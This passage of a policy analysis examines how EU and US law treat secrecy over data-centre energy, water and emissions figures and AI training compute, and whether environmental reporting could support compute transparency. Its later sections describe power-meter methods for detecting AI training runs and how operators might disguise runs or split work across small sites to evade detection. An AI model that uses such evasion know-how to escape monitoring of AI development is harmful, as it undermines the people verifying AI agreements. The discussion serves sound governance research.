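Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the Aarhus Convention, said he couldn't recall a comparable case in two decades. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam objected to the "sweeping presumption of confidentiality" and said authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection.

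Irion's objection is stronger because it doesn't depend on counting electricity use as an emission. Even if none of the figures concerned emissions, national authorities would have to weigh the public interest in each case, and a rule that settles every case in advance prevents them from doing so. The Aarhus Convention also ranks above ordinary EU legislation, so the Commission can't remove that duty through a technical regulation.

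The Commission could defend the clause by reading it more narrowly. Article 5(5) refers to the commercial exception in Directive 2003/4, so the limits on that exception might also apply. Authorities would start by assuming that a site's figures were commercially sensitive, but would still have to weigh each request and release information on emissions. EU courts generally prefer a reading that is compatible with the bloc's treaties. However, the Commission hasn't encouraged this reading. In early 2025 a senior official emailed national authorities to remind them that they were "obliged to keep confidential all information" about individual data centres.

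### Labels in place of figures

The Commission began revising the clause before the lobbying became public. Its March 2026 draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), would give each data centre a public label like the ones on refrigerators. Publishing the labels would have broken Article 5(5), so the draft made an exception for information on the label, only in the form in which it appears there, and would keep everything else about a site confidential.

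The Commission says it chose indicators that best served the scheme's purpose while respecting trade secrets, but it doesn't explain how a competitor could use the figures it left out. The draft handles security separately, by exempting data centres that exclusively support defence and civil protection from reporting. The only grounds for keeping other sites' data confidential are therefore commercial.

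Joyner and Schmidt report in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (2026) that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to scrap the clause, calling it "unlawful". The Commission published a revised draft in July and its final proposal on 21 September, but kept the clause. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had two months to object, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Campaigners urged members of Parliament to object, and WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026) singled out Article 5(5) as the part to oppose.

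Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July version. Each site gets a grade from A to G for PUE and another for water usage effectiveness, the litres of water it takes in for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. The label also covers energy sources, flexibility towards the grid and readiness to reuse waste heat. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027. Linklaters expects lenders and public buyers to use them, so a poor grade could cost an operator money.

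Microsoft's average PUE of 1.17 would earn a B under the classes in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026). The grade helps customers judge how well Microsoft runs its buildings, but because PUE is a ratio, residents can't use it to find out how much electricity a building uses.

The same problem affects water. Suppose the computers at a very large site draw 700 megawatts on average, and the site takes in 0.10 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, the most allowed for an A. It would use about 613 million litres a year. A small site whose computers draw 7 megawatts, and which takes in just over 1 litre per kilowatt-hour, would get a G but use only about 61 million litres. A town choosing between them by their labels would pick the site that uses ten times as much water.

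Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) similarly argues that the labels conceal more than they reveal. The investigative newsroom had spent a year trying to get the underlying figures. Its *Data Centre Silence* (2026) says its journalists met "a wall of silence" when they sent requests to authorities in all 27 EU countries and asked the Commission for a sample of its data.

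The newsroom then filed a complaint with the committee that reviews compliance with the Aarhus Convention. The committee can find a breach and recommend changes, but only the EU's courts can strike down an EU regulation. They could do so if, for example, the Commission refused someone access and that person challenged the refusal by arguing that the clause itself is invalid.

The Commission is using the reports to prepare minimum performance standards for data centres. Its public consultation on the standards runs until 14 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Operators can respond using what they know about their own sites, while residents and researchers have to rely on national averages.

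### What the AI Act asks of developers

While the database covers buildings, the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers models. Under Annex XI of the Act, developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini, must keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used for training (such as the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A developer that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources.

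This option makes compliance easy, but it also gives developers a good argument for keeping the figure confidential. Suppose a developer used 10²⁶ FLOP and estimated its energy use by assuming H100 chips, 40% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2. It would report about 59,000 megawatt-hours. Anyone who knew those assumptions could calculate the exact compute from that figure, without the errors that affect estimates from metered energy. The regulator would also learn almost nothing new from the estimate, because it could get the compute from the same document.

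Developers don't have to publish this documentation or submit it routinely, but they must provide it if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or a national authority requests it. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare it unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk.

Companies that build products on a model are entitled to a different set of documents, listed in Annex XII of the Act. These include the model's architecture and number of parameters, which competitors would very much like to know, though trade secrets remain protected. The list omits the model's energy use, which these companies need to calculate their own emissions.

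Article 78 requires officials who receive the documents to protect confidential business information, trade secrets and intellectual property, including source code, along with public and national security interests. They may request only data strictly necessary for their work, and must have security measures to protect it. Unlike the data-centre clause, Article 78 doesn't declare any particular figure confidential. An official who received a request for a model's training energy would have to decide whether the figure was a business secret and whether the public interest outweighed the need to keep it secret.

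In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, with a form for the information Annex XI requires. Developers enter the compute, time and energy (in megawatt-hours) used for training, and explain how they calculated the energy. For inference, they report the amount of computation in a benchmark task instead of energy, which leaves out the effects of batching, idle machines and cooling.

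A developer may write "N/A" for training energy if its hardware provider withholds information needed for an estimate. Companies that rent their computers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, could use this exception, but it should rarely apply, because a developer that knows its compute and the type of chip can make a reasonable estimate.

The Code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the documentation but doesn't commit them to it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed when it came out. Meta refused, although it had published more about the energy and emissions of its models than any of those five. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that they do.

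These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to provide documents it requests or for supplying incorrect or misleading information. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, so those that never calculated the energy used to train an older model may soon have to. Enforcement improves officials' access to the documents but gives the public no new right to see them.

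The Commission can also adopt rules on how developers measure compute and energy, so that the figures are comparable and verifiable. Without such rules, one developer could enter a metered total on the form and another a rough calculation.

### Where the EU has drawn the line

European lawmakers could have made training energy public. The article of the AI Act that covers it also requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, which they guard at least as closely. Lawmakers thought copyright holders needed that summary to defend their rights, but they treated energy as a matter for regulators, even though residents and customers also have interests to defend.

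Under the ordinary weighing test, the developer of a leading closed model could make a credible case for keeping its training energy secret. That figure can reveal how much compute was used, and it isn't clearly information on emissions.

The blanket rule for data centres is much harder to defend. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Some site figures might meet that test, such as the load factor of a campus used by only one AI developer, but a backup generator's yearly output almost certainly wouldn't. The Commission has given both figures the same protection without requiring any operator to show that disclosure would cause harm.

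The best argument for blanket confidentiality is that officials would otherwise have to assess about 50,000 figures a year if all of the roughly 2,100 eligible sites reported their 24 indicators. Officials could reduce the work by deciding which kinds of figure to release by default and letting operators apply for exceptions. The Commission has already gone through the indicators to choose which ones appear on the labels.

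Figures for a model's training energy are harder to get than data-centre figures. The Commission already has the data-centre database, so a court could order the Commission to release part of it. But the AI Office has a model's documentation only if it has requested it, and the EU's access rules don't oblige the Commission to obtain a document from a developer to meet a public request.

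## How does American law treat the secrecy claim?

Since 1970, American law has denied trade-secret protection to the emissions data that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects from sources of air pollution. This rule applies to a developer that runs gas turbines beside its computers, but mostly not to one that buys power from the grid, because the emissions come from the power stations. The grid customer's secrecy claims depend instead on public-records laws and state reporting rules, which are much less consistent.

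### The emission-data rule

Section 114 of the Clean Air Act lets the EPA demand information from anyone who runs a source of air pollution. Under section 114(c), the agency must make that information public unless the company shows that release would reveal trade secrets. This exception doesn't cover "emission data", so a company can't keep such data secret by proving that a rival would benefit. The EPA doesn't have to weigh the company's loss against the public interest, but European authorities must do so for ordinary commercial information.

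Disputes are therefore about what counts as emission data. The EPA's regulations define it as the information necessary to determine the identity, amount, frequency or concentration of what a source emits, plus a general description of the source and its location. They give more protection to information about equipment used only for research. An AI developer might call a training run research, but the turbines that power it are ordinary commercial equipment.

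A rival could use the emissions from those turbines to estimate how much electricity a site uses. Burning natural gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat, and a simple gas turbine needs roughly 9 to 11 million Btu to generate a megawatt-hour. A site whose turbines emitted 1 million tonnes in a year therefore generated between 1.7 and 2.1 million megawatt-hours, an average of about 195 to 240 megawatts. If the site took no power from the grid, that would be a close estimate of its average load. An obvious example of such a site is SpaceX's Colossus data centres near Memphis, where Anthropic rents capacity. Some of the turbines there still lacked air permits in August 2026, according to Raimonde and Maxwell.

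Secrecy is much easier to defend for most other information companies give the federal government. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, and courts used to require proof that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount each shop in the country took in food stamps. An agency can now withhold a figure if the company normally keeps it private and the government promised to do the same. A data centre's electricity bill could easily meet that standard, even if it would be of no use to a competitor.

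### The dispute over equation inputs

The EPA has already dealt with companies that feared rivals would work backwards from emissions data. In 2009 it set up the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which later supplied the data for Tomar's study of benchmarking. Many facilities calculate their emissions using equations the EPA specifies, instead of measuring them. In a simple case, a plant multiplies the tonnes of raw material it processed by the share that is carbon, then by 44/12, because a tonne of carbon becomes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A plant that processed 10,000 tonnes of material that was 75% carbon, and released all of the carbon, would report 27,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

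In July 2010 the EPA proposed to treat the inputs to these equations as emission data, since nobody can calculate the emissions without them. This classification would have made the inputs public automatically. Companies objected that the inputs would reveal how much they produced and how efficiently. In response, the EPA completed a rule in August 2011 that postponed the reporting of some inputs until 2013 and the rest until 2015. In the meantime, it published each facility's total emissions.

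In October 2014 the EPA decided, input by input, what companies had to report. It required many of the inputs but stopped asking for those whose release it thought could harm a company. Instead, the company enters those inputs into EPA software that checks the calculation without storing them, and keeps its own records in case the agency wants to inspect them.

California's public-records law makes air pollution data public even when they are trade secrets, but not the figures used to calculate them if those figures are themselves trade secrets.

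Calculations of AI emissions have the same structure, with emissions as the output and chip type, running time and utilisation as inputs that a developer would rather hide. Under either the EPA's compromise or California's rule, the developer would have to publish its emissions but could keep its utilisation secret. However, hiding an input helps only if rivals can't guess it. In the 2010 dispute, a competitor who knew the typical carbon content of a raw material could estimate a plant's throughput from its emissions. Reasonable guesses about utilisation and the grid are likewise enough to estimate the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B to within a factor of 2.5. The American precedent supports withholding the details of a calculation much more strongly than withholding its result.

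That precedent may soon matter less, because in September 2025 the EPA proposed to end the reporting programme for most industries and suspend it until 2034 for the oil and gas operations that would remain. It argued that the Clean Air Act didn't require the reports and that ending them would save businesses up to $2.4 billion. The programme covers gas plants that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year, and a data centre's turbines would reach that level at an average output of only about 5 megawatts. Section 114(c) would still apply without the programme, but it gives the public access only to what the EPA collects.

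### Google's water use in The Dalles

Water use isn't an air emission, so the EPA's rule didn't help residents of The Dalles, a small city in Oregon where Google has run data centres since 2006. In 2021 the city was considering an agreement under which Google would build two more and pay for $28.5 million of improvements to the water system. The Oregonian/OregonLive, a Portland newspaper, asked how much water Google already used. The city refused, saying the figure was Google's trade secret.

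In Oregon, a district attorney can review a local government's refusal to release records. The district attorney for Wasco County ordered The Dalles to release the figures. The city sued the newspaper to avoid releasing them, and Google covered the city's legal costs. The city's case was difficult because, even if it proved that the figures were trade secrets, Oregon law would still have required their release if the public interest demanded it.

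The court never ruled, because the city settled in December 2022, released ten years of figures and agreed to provide them in future. Google's water use had nearly tripled in five years, reaching about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total. Residents had needed that information a year earlier, when the council approved the new agreement.

A competitor could also use the figure to estimate how much power Google's computers drew. If Google took in 1 to 2 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour they used, 355 million gallons implies an average load of about 75 to 155 megawatts. That range is wide, and it would not show which chips were running or what they were doing. Google has since listed water use by location in its annual environmental reports, which undermines the claim that the figure had to stay secret. But a settlement sets no legal precedent, so another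 city could still make the same claim on behalf of another company.

### Non-disclosure agreements

Residents can request records only for projects they know about. Companies often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before revealing who they are or how much power and water they will need. These agreements generally can't override public-records laws, but they discourage officials from volunteering information. Many also require officials to warn the company when someone requests a record, which gives it time to go to court.

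Lawmakers in several states, including Florida and Wisconsin, considered bills in 2026 to ban or limit these agreements for data centres. Companies have a legitimate reason for secrecy early on, because landowners raise their prices when they learn that a technology company is buying. That reason disappears once the company owns the land. It doesn't justify hiding a site's electricity and water use from people deciding whether to support the project. Hiding this information is even less justified once the site is running.

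### California's emissions law

California's SB 253 requires companies to report emissions for the whole business, including emissions from the electricity they buy. California became the first state to require such reports when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in 2023, according to *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026). The law applies to American companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue worldwide. Their reports must include emissions outside the state. Marketplace puts the number of companies at about 2,500.

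Companies had to report their Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions first. The California Air Resources Board, which runs the scheme, set a deadline of 10 August 2026 but moved it to 10 November, according to Deloitte's *California Climate Legislation Update*. Scope 3 reports were due to start in 2027.

Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce had sued in 2024 to stop the law. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) lists their three arguments: that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak, that it conflicted with the Clean Air Act, and that it burdened trade between states. None of these concerns trade secrets. If companywide totals exposed valuable secrets, the groups would probably have made that argument prominently.

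The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on the First Amendment claim on 9 November, a day before the deadline. In a split decision, it allowed California to require Scope 1 and 2 reports but found the Scope 3 requirement probably unconstitutional. It also blocked a companion law, SB 261, that would have made companies report their financial risks from climate change.

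The judges treated the two kinds of emissions report differently because American courts protect commercial speech less than other speech. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority considered Scope 1 and 2 reports to be commercial speech. These reports contain facts about a company's own operations, and the judges thought they "function like product warnings in capital markets". California therefore needed to show only that it had a substantial interest and that the rule fit that interest reasonably well. The court accepted the state's aims of informing investors and cutting emissions, and it credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% after similar rules.

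The court also rejected two suggestions for a less demanding law. One was that California should have limited the rule to publicly traded companies, which would have exempted OpenAI. The other was that the state could have estimated companies' emissions itself. Outside estimates are a poor substitute in this industry, as the wide range of estimates for Anthropic's 2028 emissions shows.

The court concluded that California would probably lose its defense of the Scope 3 reporting requirement. Scope 3 reports concern what the court called "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain", which the judges found too weakly connected to the reporting company's own business to count as commercial speech. They therefore applied the strictest constitutional test, under which a state must have a compelling interest and a narrowly designed rule.

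The ruling is provisional because the court decided only whether to block the laws while the case continues. A lower court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can survive without the Scope 3 provision. WilmerHale warns that if it can't, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could also fall.

### Trade secrets as property

A law requiring energy figures for individual models would probably face the trade-secret argument that the Chamber of Commerce didn't make. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it publishes them. Monsanto had given the EPA research data about its pesticides. The court found that Monsanto could have a claim over data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not over data it submitted later, when it knew the EPA might release them and still chose to apply for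 permission to sell the products.

A state can't remove the problem just by announcing its disclosure rule in advance, though. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette, holding that it took the companies' trade secrets without compensation. A cigarette recipe is closer to a model's design than to its energy use, but energy per token on named chips could reveal enough for a developer to make a serious claim. The same claim would be hard to make about a companywide total.

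In December 2025 xAI sued to stop a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, claiming that the law took trade secrets and violated the First Amendment.

### Why a developer that rents may report little

Leading developers may be able to comply with SB 253 while leaving out most of their emissions. The law follows the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an international accounting standard, under which companies commonly count emissions from the operations they control. Who controls a rented computer depends on the arrangement:

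| Arrangement | Who normally counts the electricity under Scope 2 | Would it appear in the developer's first report? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer owns the building and the computers | The developer | Yes |
| The developer rents space for its own computers | Usually the developer, because it runs the machines | Usually |
| The developer rents a whole site, including the computers | Either company, depending on the contract | Possibly |
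| The developer buys computing as a cloud service | The cloud company | No |

A similar rule applies to on-site turbines. If SpaceX operates the turbines at Colossus, their emissions belong in SpaceX's Scope 1 total, even when the electricity runs Anthropic's models. Anthropic could count its share of those emissions as Scope 3.

The resulting gap could be very large. Suppose that OpenAI's computers used 7 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 70% of what its average capacity that year could have used, on a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. They would have caused about 2.8 million tonnes of emissions, excluding cooling. If OpenAI's offices used 20,000 megawatt-hours on a grid that emits half as much per kilowatt-hour, they would have added 4,000 tonnes. If OpenAI counted all of its rented computing as Scope 3, it would report the 4,000 tonnes from its offices and omit the 2.8 million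 from its computers.

Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX all have enough revenue to fall under SB 253, so their reports should still include the missing emissions, though not broken down by tenant. SpaceX's report could be especially informative because its share prospectus didn't address emissions.

Before the ruling, it looked as if the two developers could delay reporting most of their emissions by about a year. Raimonde and Maxwell pointed out in August that the companies could wait until Scope 3 reports began in 2027. Now the companies may never have to report those emissions to California. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive would require both to report all their emissions by 2029, though the EU has already narrowed and delayed that law.

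The Ninth Circuit's reasoning fits rented computers badly. OpenAI knows which companies host its models, pays them under large contracts and decides what the machines do, so the emissions are far less diffuse than those of a supplier's supplier. California could try a narrower rule that requires companies to count the electricity used by computers they rent, and defend it as covering information about their own operations. No court has considered such a rule, and classifying these emissions as Scope 3 would still weaken the state's case, because the court blocked Scope 3 reporting as a whole.

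### What OpenAI and Anthropic filed

OpenAI has filed its report but declined to share it. Filing with the state doesn't yet make the figures public, so Leitmotiv could still complain on 3 December that OpenAI hadn't published a path for reducing its emissions. Anthropic worked with Watershed to prepare for the same deadline, but by early December nobody had reported whether it had filed.

Anthropic may have been legally allowed to file very little. In December 2024 the Air Resources Board announced that companies could base their first reports on information they already had or were collecting. It later said that a company that wasn't collecting emissions data at that time could submit a statement saying so. This leniency applied only to the first year. Penalties are capped at $500,000 a year, which is small for companies of this size.

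The size of OpenAI's total should show how it treated rented computers. A few thousand tonnes would mean it had reported little more than its offices, while a few million would mean it had included much of its computing. OpenAI said in August that it was coordinating with its data centre partners before the deadline. This is a small hint that it included some of their sites, because it would have had less reason to coordinate if it planned to leave them out.

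Even the larger number would tell competitors little, because OpenAI has already announced its capacity. A rival could use the emissions mainly to make a rough estimate of how busy the computers were. For the public, the same number would replace outside estimates such as Leitmotiv's, which comes to about 116 million tonnes for 2026 to 2030. (The figure of 127 million is the same estimate in American tons.)

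### The proposed federal survey

The Energy Information Administration (EIA) wants to collect electricity figures directly from data centres, regardless of who rents them. It began with three voluntary pilot studies in March 2026. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and asked each about at least one site. The questions included energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics and servers.

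The full survey, proposed on 27 November, would cover every American data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, twice the threshold for the EU's database. A campus of several buildings that share power and cooling would also have to report, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The EIA plans to run the survey in 2027 and ask about the previous year.

Voltgrid News reports that the notice describes the survey's subject as energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics", but doesn't list the questions. Nobody outside the agency can yet tell whether operators would have to separate AI from other computing or name their tenants. If neither is required, the survey will improve estimates of data centres' energy use but won't show how much of it is for AI.

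The notice also leaves open whether companies must answer. The EIA told senators in April that it planned a mandatory survey, according to *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (2026), from Elizabeth Warren's Senate office. A voluntary survey would probably miss many of the companies that guard their figures most closely. Cost is a weak reason to refuse, since the EIA's estimates work out to roughly $830 per response. Comments on the proposal close on 26 January 2027.

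The EIA would publish only combined figures, so people in a town like The Dalles couldn't use the survey to learn about their local data centre. The agency would collect the answers under a 2018 confidentiality law that restricts them to statistical use, and an official who knowingly reveals one company's answers can face up to five years in prison. That law keeps a company's electricity use secret even if release would be harmless, whereas the emission-data rule in section 114(c) doesn't let a company keep its emissions secret even if it proves that their release would cause competitive harm.

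More detailed information may also come from a bipartisan affordability and jobs bill, which 商傳媒 reports Congress passed on 1 December. The bill would require the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its existing survey of electricity suppliers. The EIA publishes much of that form's data by supplier. If it did the same for computing sites, the figures for a small utility with only one large data centre would effectively reveal that site's consumption.

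A bill in the House of Representatives would go much further. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) describes the Data Center Oversight Act, which Eugene Vindman, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced at the end of October. The bill would require the EIA to collect and publish information about existing and proposed data centres, including who owns them and how much energy and water they use. Operators would also have to disclose any costs that utilities could pass on to other customers, and any non-disclosure agreements with public officials. They could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to report or for giving misleading answers. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January.

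## Can environmental reporting stand in for compute transparency?

Some people who want AI developers to report their electricity use care less about emissions than about who is training the most powerful models. They want compute transparency, meaning that developers report their training compute or computing capacity to governments or the public. Governments could use energy figures as a proxy for compute, or borrow the methods of environmental law to collect compute figures directly.

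In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued for monitoring compute. A large training run needs thousands of accelerators, which officials can count and only a few companies make. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide. More compute has also generally produced more capable models. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

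Even supporters of monitoring compute see it as second best. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that rules would ideally ban dangerous AI directly, but that this is impossible while people understand the dangers so poorly. It instead proposes checking that nobody is using chips for large training runs.

### The thresholds

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, which can include models below that threshold, but the list doesn't have to give their training compute.

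President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, above which developers had to report training runs to the Commerce Department. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report its location and capacity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California and New York have since used the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in their own laws. California requires developers who cross it to publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, but not to report the compute itself. Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

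The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is meant for the most powerful models, but it may already be too high to cover all of them. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that he counted models that had advanced the frontier among them. Some could still cross California's threshold, because the state counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the initial training run.

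### What an energy total can check

Energy figures can show that a site is too small for a large training run. One megawatt of NVIDIA's B200s, running at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic for a year, would do about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. No site below the 1-megawatt cut-off in the proposed American survey could therefore reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year with those chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends starting this way, by excluding as much hardware as possible because it couldn't support a large training run. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is harder to police by site size, because the same megawatt at 40% utilisation would do about three times that much in a year.

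Energy data can also help identify large clusters. A cluster of H100s that just met the 2023 order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, counted in 8-bit arithmetic, would contain about 50,000 chips and draw roughly 73 megawatts. Its electricity bill would stand out, but its cooling equipment would also stand out in satellite images.

A regulator that already has a declared compute figure could use energy data to check it. In the earlier example, a 10²⁶ FLOP run on H100s would use about 59,000 megawatt-hours at 40% utilisation. If a developer used that much electricity but declared 10²⁵ FLOP, the figures would imply that its chips ran at only 4% of their peak speed, and the regulator would want to know why. If the developer declared 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead, the regulator probably wouldn't question it, because the implied utilisation of 28% is believable.

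The test works only if the electricity is known to have gone into training. At Sam Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours per query, 59,000 megawatt-hours would also have run ChatGPT for about ten weeks in mid-2025. Most large developers both train and run models, and a yearly total doesn't show how much electricity went to each.

### Power meters and international agreements

Researchers who design checks for international AI agreements want much more detailed power data. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Answering users' requests produces a less regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether an inspector could tell the two apart with a meter on a site's electricity supply. The inspector then wouldn't have to trust the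 operator's staff or any equipment the operator controls.

In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, with false alarms 1% of the time. It needed only five minutes of readings, taken at least twice a second. Operators who tried to hide a run could often escape notice for five minutes, but even against the best disguise the researchers found, a day of readings exposed at least 87% of runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise roughly doubled to quadrupled the compute needed to train an equally good model.

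These results come from a mathematical model of a data centre, and nobody has yet repeated them at a real one. The meter also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger it. Reinforcement learning may be harder to detect, because a model spends much of that stage generating answers, which looks more like inference.

An inspector also has to know that a site exists before metering it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests finding undeclared data centres through suppliers' records, satellite and infrared images, and inspections of suspicious sites. It expects well-hidden sites and training spread over many small clusters to be hard to detect with these methods. Ordinary energy statistics may help. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, cites federal data on how commercial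 buildings are cooled, a useful baseline for spotting a building that needs far more cooling than its neighbours.

Environmental reporting supplies almost none of the data that compute transparency requires. Live monitoring at two readings a second produces about 63 million readings a year, while the EU's database collects 24 indicators per site. The security case for secrecy is also strongest for live readings. An inspector could receive them in confidence, but an environmental agency would have no reason to publish them.

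### How an energy threshold drifts

Suppose a government wanted to avoid asking about compute and instead regulated any training run that used more than 59,000 megawatt-hours, to match 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s. By Epoch AI's figures, B200s do about 1.76 times as much arithmetic for each watt of computing equipment. With the same utilisation and cooling overhead, the threshold would work out as follows:

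| Chip and number format | Compute allowed by 59,000 MWh (FLOP) | Energy for 10²⁶ FLOP (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 59,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 29,500 |
| B200, 16-bit | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 33,500 |
| B200, 8-bit | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 17,000 |

A developer that upgraded its chips and moved to 8-bit arithmetic could do 3.5 times as much training without crossing the threshold. The gain from 8-bit arithmetic is usually smaller in practice, because developers keep some calculations in 16 bits, but the switch would still allow more training under the same threshold. The government could lower the threshold every year, but to decide how far, it would have to ask developers which chips and number formats they were using. It might as well ask them to report their compute directly.

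McCandlish's figures suggest that a compute threshold drifts too, because better methods get more capability from the same amount of computation. An energy threshold drifts with both kinds of progress. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, identified another weakness in both thresholds. Governments had assumed that bigger pretraining runs were the way to better models, just as developers were turning to "reasoning" models, which do more computing while they answer. Training totals don't include the compute used for answering.

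### Environmental law as a model

Environmental law may be more useful to compute regulators for its methods than for its data. Most large American fossil-fuel power stations measure their emissions continuously, and the EPA publishes hourly figures that include fuel burned and electricity generated. These stations compete with one another, and the industry has operated under this disclosure for decades. In the EU's carbon market, independent verifiers check each plant's yearly report. The EPA's handling of equation inputs shows how an agency can check a calculation while the company keeps the most sensitive parts.

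Environmental law also uses proxies. The EU's carbon market covers plants that can burn fuel at a rate above 20 megawatts, whatever they emit, because capacity is easy to check in advance. Compute thresholds similarly determine whom a regulator should look at more closely.

Legal scholars have drawn the comparison mainly for a different purpose. Andrew Selbst, in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017), proposed that police forces write algorithmic impact statements before adopting predictive software. He modelled them on the environmental impact statements that American agencies prepare before approving major projects. Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), is more sceptical of such borrowing. She argues that risk regulation, which developed partly in environmental law, brings "policy baggage", and that it suits harms officials can measure and add up but deals badly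 with injuries to individual rights. Neither was writing about training compute, but Kaminski's objection applies to it fairly well, since nobody can say how much danger another 10²⁵ FLOP adds.

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a public register of emissions records harm directly. Compute is only an input to a model that might be harmful, depending on what the developer trained and how carefully. This difference also weakens emissions law as a precedent for compute disclosure. American and European law override secrecy for emissions because they enter air that everyone shares, and a developer could fairly argue that this reason does not apply to its FLOP count.

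Environmental agencies also mostly learn what happened last year, which is soon enough for tracking emissions, but an official worried about a dangerous model wants to know before the developer releases it. Environmental reporting also relies on most companies being honest and on audits to catch the rest. Mauricio Baker, one of the three researchers behind the power-meter study, looked instead to nuclear treaties in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Arms inspectors assume that a government may be cheating, which is closer to what an international AI agreement would face. Environmental law is a better model for ordinary domestic reporting, where regulators can identify, locate and penalize the company.

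### The risk of tying the two together

A cloud company that publishes a site's electricity use today risks complaints from neighbours and perhaps a little analysis by rivals. If the same figure could trigger a safety investigation or place the site under an arms-control agreement, the company would have a new and more respectable reason to withhold it. Its lawyers could say that the figure revealed sensitive computing capacity, and cite the government's own use of it as evidence.

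No government has yet tried using environmental reporting in place of compute transparency, so the evidence is indirect. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its energy use when it stopped disclosing its compute, so it may already treat the two as a single secret. The EU's data-centre rules show how easily officials extend confidentiality from a few revealing figures to everything in a database. If reporting were required only above an energy threshold, a developer could also divide its work among more sites to stay below it, as American power companies apparently did by shifting emissions to plants too small to report.

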